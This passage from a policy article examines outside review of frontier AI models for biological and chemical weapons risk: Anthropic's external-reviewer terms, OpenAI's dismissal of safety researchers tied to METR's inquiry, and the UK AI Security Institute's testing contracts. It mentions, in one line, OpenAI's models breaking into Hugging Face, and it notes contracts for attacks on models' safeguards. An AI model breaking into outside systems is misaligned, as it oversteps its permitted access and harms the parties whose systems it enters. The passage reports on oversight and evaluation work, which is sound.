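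Outside reviewers would see everything except passages that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They would judge the company's reasoning, say where they disagree, and assess whether the redactions were reasonable. Their report would be public, and they could publish whatever else they liked, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. Under these terms, Relman could have named the company and said that its protections were inadequate.

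Under the policy, reviewers should have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family or romantic ties to anyone at the company, or live with anyone who works there. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

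A firm with many developer clients and a few other clients might still qualify, because it would not depend "entirely" on developers. The policy also does not specify who pays the reviewers. It treats the practice as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for this work.

These rules have a large gap for biology. Outside review is compulsory only if the public report omits important information and covers a model that meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore meet both of the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without requiring an outside review. The trust can still ask for one, but the policy calls for reviewers who know how AI evaluations can mislead and does not specifically require biologists. Anthropic may, however, divide a report among reviewers with different expertise.

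The reviewers may also comment too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the trust. Anthropic then has up to a week to give it to the reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust see the report. None of these terms apply to experts whom Anthropic hires to test a model, who may still work under stricter agreements.

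### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs the developer's employees to be willing to share information with it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

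OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

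The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything improper in their contact with METR.

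OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. The dismissals could not have suppressed METR's findings on the break-in, because METR had already published them in late August.

The dismissals could affect later investigations. The three dismissed employees wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also said that current employees had become afraid to speak up. If so, an evaluator could keep its formal access and still learn less, because staff would answer its questions more cautiously. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches of its rules, but such a promise would not settle a dispute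 over why someone lost their job.

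## Could the same experts have done this work for governments instead?

Governments could have hired the same experts, and the British government began doing so in September 2023. Governments could also have afforded them in August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4, but none is known to have wanted such tests then or to have had access to the model.

### A long record of government work

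Governments produced much of the knowledge that AI developers later wanted. The US biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials who defend against such weapons still need people who understand them, and often hire them from outside government.

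Gryphon Scientific earned much of its income from government work. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The US National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits, so that a federal advisory board could recommend what to do next. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* describes the four parts of the 2016 assessment: laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks on laboratories, misuse of information, and benefits. In the part on misuse of information, Gryphon studied much the same question as in its later work on Claude, which was how much a malicious person could gain from scientific knowledge.

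G2Xchange, a commercial service that tracks US government contracts, values Gryphon's direct federal contracts at $72.8 million in total. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles administration for the Pentagon, accounts for 31% of this, or about $22 million. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accounts for 21%, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for about 10% each. The total may include money that agencies had the option to spend but didn't. Federal Compass, a similar service, estimated Gryphon's federal income at $4.9 million a year as of 2020.

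RAND's government work is much larger in scale. GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* describes an agreement under which the Pentagon could order research on subjects including technology, cyber and intelligence until the end of 2025. Officials could probably have ordered something like RAND's exercise on biological attacks under a contract like this.

Some of the individual experts had also worked for governments. Casagrande had inspected weapons for the United Nations, and David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later tested an unnamed company's chatbot, had worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House. Developers who hired such people were often paying for knowledge that public money had helped to build.

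### What the British government bought

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. That month it started the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI. The taskforce's advisers soon included Paul Christiano, who had helped design the first responsible scaling policy, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including Gryphon, RAND, ARC Evals and Trail of Bits.

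Gryphon's first British AI contract was small. Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, an entry in a public spending database, lists £52,776 for a study of whether language models could speed up progress in the life sciences. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), the government's announcement as reproduced by North East Technology Park, describes this and two other new contracts as research on topics such as how AI can improve human capabilities in specialised fields. That same month, Gryphon listed an unnamed G7 government, probably Britain's, among its AI clients.

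A larger contract followed on December 15, 2023, nine days after Casagrande described his work on Claude to US senators. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI safety programmes* (2024) gives an original price of about $334,500 for eight weeks from January. DSIT later added four weeks at the same weekly rate of roughly $41,800. The extension suggests officials wanted more of the work, though the project may have run late.

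DSIT held no competition for this contract, saying that for "technical reasons" only Gryphon could supply the service. It used the same wording for Trail of Bits' contract to develop tests of models' cyber abilities, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). Officials in a hurry have a reason to call a supplier unique, so the wording is weak evidence that nobody else could have done the work.

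Other suppliers soon appeared. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) shows that four suppliers bid for a contract for automated tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, and that Deloitte's British firm won. Deloitte also won a second contract, which had three bidders. Under that contract, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the firm would write questions and marking rubrics, supply experts whose scores could be compared with the models' scores, mark answers and support uplift studies. Anthropic and OpenAI had bought much the same services from Gryphon.

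The institute hired others for narrower jobs. DSIT paid FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, for biology tests of models that can use tools (DSIT, 2024). It commissioned Imperial College Projects to measure whether models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts (DSIT, *Human Uplift Studies*, 2024). PublicTechnology reports that Pattern Labs would devise both new ways around models' protections and defences against those methods. DSIT then hired RAND's European arm to measure how much models help people with cyberattacks (DSIT, 2025).

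| Supplier | Work | Value | Date | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber tests | £406,100 | September 2023 | DSIT |
| Gryphon | Language models in the life sciences | £52,776 | October 2023 | Consolidate |
| Gryphon | Research for the institute's safety programmes | £392,487 | December 2023 | DSIT |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests for models with tools | £235,084 | January 2024 | DSIT |
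| Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 | July 2024 | DSIT |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory uplift study | About £210,000 | August 2024 | DSIT |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on models' protections | Almost £460,000 | September 2024 | PublicTechnology |
| RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | January 2025 | DSIT |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests, marking, support for uplift studies | £950,000 | February 2025 | DSIT |

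These nine contracts total about £3.8 million over 17 months. The institute's spending also included its own staff and computing.

Like the developers, government staff automated some of the experts' marking. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how UK AISI had specialists write a detailed marking rubric, which a language model then used to grade other models' laboratory plans. One harmless task was to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. When two human experts checked a sample of the plans that the automatic grader had called feasible, they lowered the marks of more than 70% of them. The grader had often been too lenient about one detail that the rubric required, so governments still needed specialists to find its mistakes.

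### Four conditions

The British contracts show what a government could buy once it decided to. To take the developers' place from the beginning, a government would have needed available experts, officials who wanted the work done and could arrange a contract in time, and an unrestricted model to test.

| Condition | August 2022 | Mid-2023 | From November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts available | Biologists and security specialists probably; AI engineers scarce | Same | Yes, as Britain recruited more engineers |
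| A government wanted the work | No public sign of it | Yes in Britain; growing interest in the US | Yes in Britain; divided in the US |
| Contract possible in time | Probably, through existing US arrangements | Yes | Yes |
| Unrestricted model to test | No known government access | Promised to Britain | Partly; the terms of early access are unclear |

### Were the experts available?

Gryphon worked for developers and the US government at the same time. *Gryphon Scientific*, the firm's profile in the contracts database HigherGov, shows that it was still winning federal awards in February 2024. The profile also lists a $2.4 million FEMA order on CBRN threats that ran from August 2023 to July 2024. HigherGov lists another order, worth up to $11.8 million over five years from June 2023, under a purchasing agreement whose number matches one of Gryphon's. In the same period, the firm was testing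 Claude, helping RAND and preparing tests for several developers.

Gryphon's hours on one US government order fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, but this is not good evidence that developers' projects displaced government ones. OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award* names Gryphon as the supplier of modelling support to the US health department's preparedness office. HigherGov records 4,055 hours of work on that order in 2023 and 3,066 in 2024. The amount billed stayed at $462,000 because the average rate rose from $114 to $151 an hour. The office may have needed fewer but more senior people, and Gryphon also changed hands in 2024.

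Work for developers seems to have expanded the expertise that governments could buy. Gryphon's virologists learned how to test a model and then sold related skills to Britain, and Casagrande shared early findings with the White House. If a government had hired them first, it would have had to pay for them to learn this.

AI engineers were harder for governments to recruit than biologists. In its October report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. It admitted that it couldn't match their pay and hoped the mission would attract them instead. This had some success. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024. It had hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. But in August 2022, even a government with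 plenty of virologists under contract would have had few people who could show them how to test a model.

### Did any government want the work?

There is no public sign that a government wanted to test language models for weapons risks in August 2022. ChatGPT came out three months later. US agencies had been buying Gryphon's advice for about 15 years, but the firm's known work on this risk began when Anthropic approached it in February 2023. An intelligence agency may have commissioned such work in secret.

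American officials took an interest during 2023, but different agencies wanted different things. By October 2023, Gryphon had said that the US government was a client for its AI tests, without naming the agency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence, sponsored a report from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In that report, *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) judged that chatbots were no better than web searches for research in some circumstances. They thought AI would shorten timelines and lower barriers, but was highly unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic new abilities.

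LaLonde and colleagues examined biological agents but not how an attacker might release them, whereas Gryphon's questions for Claude had covered both. LaLonde's team also looked closely at specialised biology tools, such as programs that design proteins, which they considered harder to use than chatbots but more powerful. They worked through seven imagined cases, from a "dabbler" looking for a known pathogen to a state developing a new one. This is a useful threat assessment, but it serves a different purpose from a test that puts the same questions to a model hundreds of times.

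The Department of Homeland Security, which President Biden had asked to study AI and CBRN threats, decided against government red teaming of private models. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, explained the decision in a July interview with Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast. Her staff had spoken to all the major developers of language models, as well as allies, researchers and trade associations. The department instead recommended giving developers guidelines and benchmarks for their own tests. It had found that AI was not yet making chemical or biological threats easier to create, and Callahan said working on the department's report had left her less worried.

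Callahan based her case for common standards on the internet advertising industry of the early 2000s, where each company applied voluntary rules in its own way. She feared that vague promises about AI would lead to the same race to the bottom. Her concern supports writing standards but is a poor reason not to test models, since officials who have never tried to extract dangerous information from a model will find it hard to judge whether a benchmark is too easy or whether a developer's tests missed something.

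Her account also suggests that developers might have welcomed more government testing. Some had hired chemists and biologists, others relied on their ordinary security teams, and some asked the department to examine their work. She did not name them. She left the analysis of nuclear and radiological threats to the Department of Energy, which was preparing a classified report. Much of the knowledge needed for that analysis is secret, so developers could not easily have bought it.

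In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory began working with OpenAI to assess how well GPT-4o could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) lists these tasks as growing cells, separating material in a centrifuge and putting foreign genetic material into an organism. The project combined a government laboratory's scientists and equipment with OpenAI's model. It could address the tacit-knowledge objection, which a chatbot quiz cannot. But it began almost two years after OpenAI first recruited testers for GPT-4. Pannu and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins and RAND, counted it among only a handful of such efforts and urged governments to move faster.

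### Could a government have hired them in time?

Britain moved quickly. It signed its contract with Trail of Bits on September 18, 2023, about three months after the Taskforce began. The contract's title refers to the second and third months of a phase, so some work probably started earlier. Gryphon began its larger project a month after DSIT awarded the contract, over the Christmas holidays.

Skipping the competition saved time. Deloitte's second contract, which went through an open competition, was advertised in 2024 and signed in February 2025. Developers can release a new model in less time than that, so a government that held a full competition for each round of tests might always be testing the previous generation of models.

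American agencies had other ways to act quickly. Gryphon already held a general purchasing agreement under which agencies could place orders, and the health department's order for modelling support had attracted only one bidder. The National Cancer Institute planned to buy data on radiation injuries from Gryphon without seeking competing quotes, although it invited objections from other suppliers. Gryphon was therefore a familiar supplier, and officials would not have had to start from nothing, but this does not prove that an agency could have arranged AI tests within weeks in 2022.

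### Could a government have tested an unrestricted model?

Access to models was the hardest condition to meet. Before March 2023, anyone who wanted to test GPT-4 needed permission from OpenAI or one of its partners, and no known law required OpenAI to give a government access. A government could have bought access to older public models, but these were weaker and had their usual protections.

OpenAI might have agreed if a government had asked. In the autumn of 2022 Microsoft let a small group of national security experts use GPT-4, so at least some people with a government background had access to it. It is unknown whether any of them were officials or used a version without safeguards. RAND also got access to two models for its 2023 exercise, with their usual safeguards in place.

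Britain did ask, and several developers promised early and deeper access in June 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented this in September as a commitment the companies had "already" made, but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure the access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test new models before and after release. UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to that month. (UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.)

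According to Hogarth, the institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, and its two priorities for misuse were chemical and biological risks and cyberattacks. But the first technical results it published came from tests in April 2024 on models that were already public, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. It is unclear how many of the early tests used versions that did not refuse requests. The institute clearly had deeper access by the autumn of 2025. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the British and American institutes to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

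Developers gave all of this access voluntarily, so one that disliked a government's findings could have offered less access the next time. Private evaluators face the same pressure, but a government has more ways to respond because it can pass laws and is a large customer.

### Cheap to buy, easy to ignore

On price alone, the case for government testing is very strong. At the average rates on its health contract, 150 hours of Gryphon's time would have cost a US agency $17,000 to $23,000, less than 1% of the FEMA order that Gryphon was carrying out in the same year. The fees for all of the GPT-4 testers, at most about $200,000 by the earlier estimate, would have been less than a tenth of that order. Weapons specialists may charge more than the average, and the engineers and computing would have cost extra, but a government could easily have afforded several times these amounts.

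The public might also have got more for the money. Each developer paid for tests of its own models and kept most of the results. A government could have put the same questions to every developer's model, compared the answers and shared its findings with all the developers. It could also have drawn on secret intelligence about who wants such weapons and what has stopped them. Britain published some previously classified information about AI risks before the Bletchley summit, so officials could combine intelligence with knowledge of AI when they chose to.

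The opposing argument is that a government would have bought the experts' knowledge and not used it. Without a developer's help, an agency with Gryphon's questions in 2022 could not have put them to an unreleased model or changed the model's training in response. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security recommended against testing private models even though some developers had asked for help, which also suggests that a government might not have used the knowledge.

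An early study might have reassured officials too much. Casagrande suspected that tests in 2022 would have found little risk, and a busy agency could then have dropped the issue. But if officials had asked newer models the same questions a year later, they would have seen how fast the models were improving, without having to simulate older versions as Gryphon did.

There is a convincing case that governments could have done this testing cheaply from the summer of 2023 onwards, because Britain then hired the experts and obtained promises of access within months. In August 2022 a government probably could not have done so. It could have paid the experts, but it would also have needed an official who saw the risk before ChatGPT existed and persuaded OpenAI to share an unreleased model. Britain hired Gryphon about eight months after Anthropic did. The delay mattered because Anthropic had by then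 used the firm's findings to write its first safety policy.

### Where the expertise went

In April 2024 Deloitte bought almost all of Gryphon's assets. Deloitte (2024) said the purchase would strengthen its services to the US government, especially in health, and that Gryphon's scientists, programmers and policy specialists would join the firm. So governments did not lose these people to the AI companies, although developers have since hired some biosecurity specialists of their own.

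Developers also kept access to these experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff wrote questions about biological weapons for Anthropic, and its British firm won the two contracts from UK AISI. The British firm is a separate company from the American consulting business that bought Gryphon, so it is unknown whether former Gryphon employees worked on those contracts. Still, the sale put Gryphon's expertise inside a much larger organisation, which could offer the same service to a developer and to the government checking that developer.

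The US government meanwhile lost much of its own expertise. At the end of President Biden's term, a White House team of as many as 30 people worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Former officials said the team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned in 2025, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The White House removed all the staff of its pandemic office and closed a health security unit at the National Security Council.

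The cuts also reached organisations that had studied AI and biology. The administration broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. Between them, they had produced the 2024 report on CBRN threats and sponsored MITRE's study. Callahan's office had already faced closure while writing its report, before Congress extended the office. The government's AI testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, survived. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for federal agencies to evaluate models for biological risks, but CSIS warned that the administration had proposed cutting the institute's budget.

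To fill the gaps, the White House relied on a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject, and a part-timer from RAND. This put it in a much weaker position to hire outside experts, because an agency needs at least a few specialists of its own to know whom to hire, what to ask for and whether the answer is good.

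By August 2026 the White House had begun to rebuild. It had revived the pandemic office that spring, as Ebola spread in Africa, and was reportedly starting an initiative on biological risks with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing", and argued that the Biden-era rules on screening orders for genetic material had been inadequate despite the large staff who worked on them. That may be true, but the administration's replacement rules were by then a year overdue.

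In April 2023, an outside specialist warned the White House about AI's biological risks. The US government now gets some of its knowledge of AI and biology from the companies themselves. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in San Francisco in July 2025, and in 2026 it held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Officials need their own specialists to check what developers tell them, and Britain was able to hire Gryphon for about £33,000 a week.
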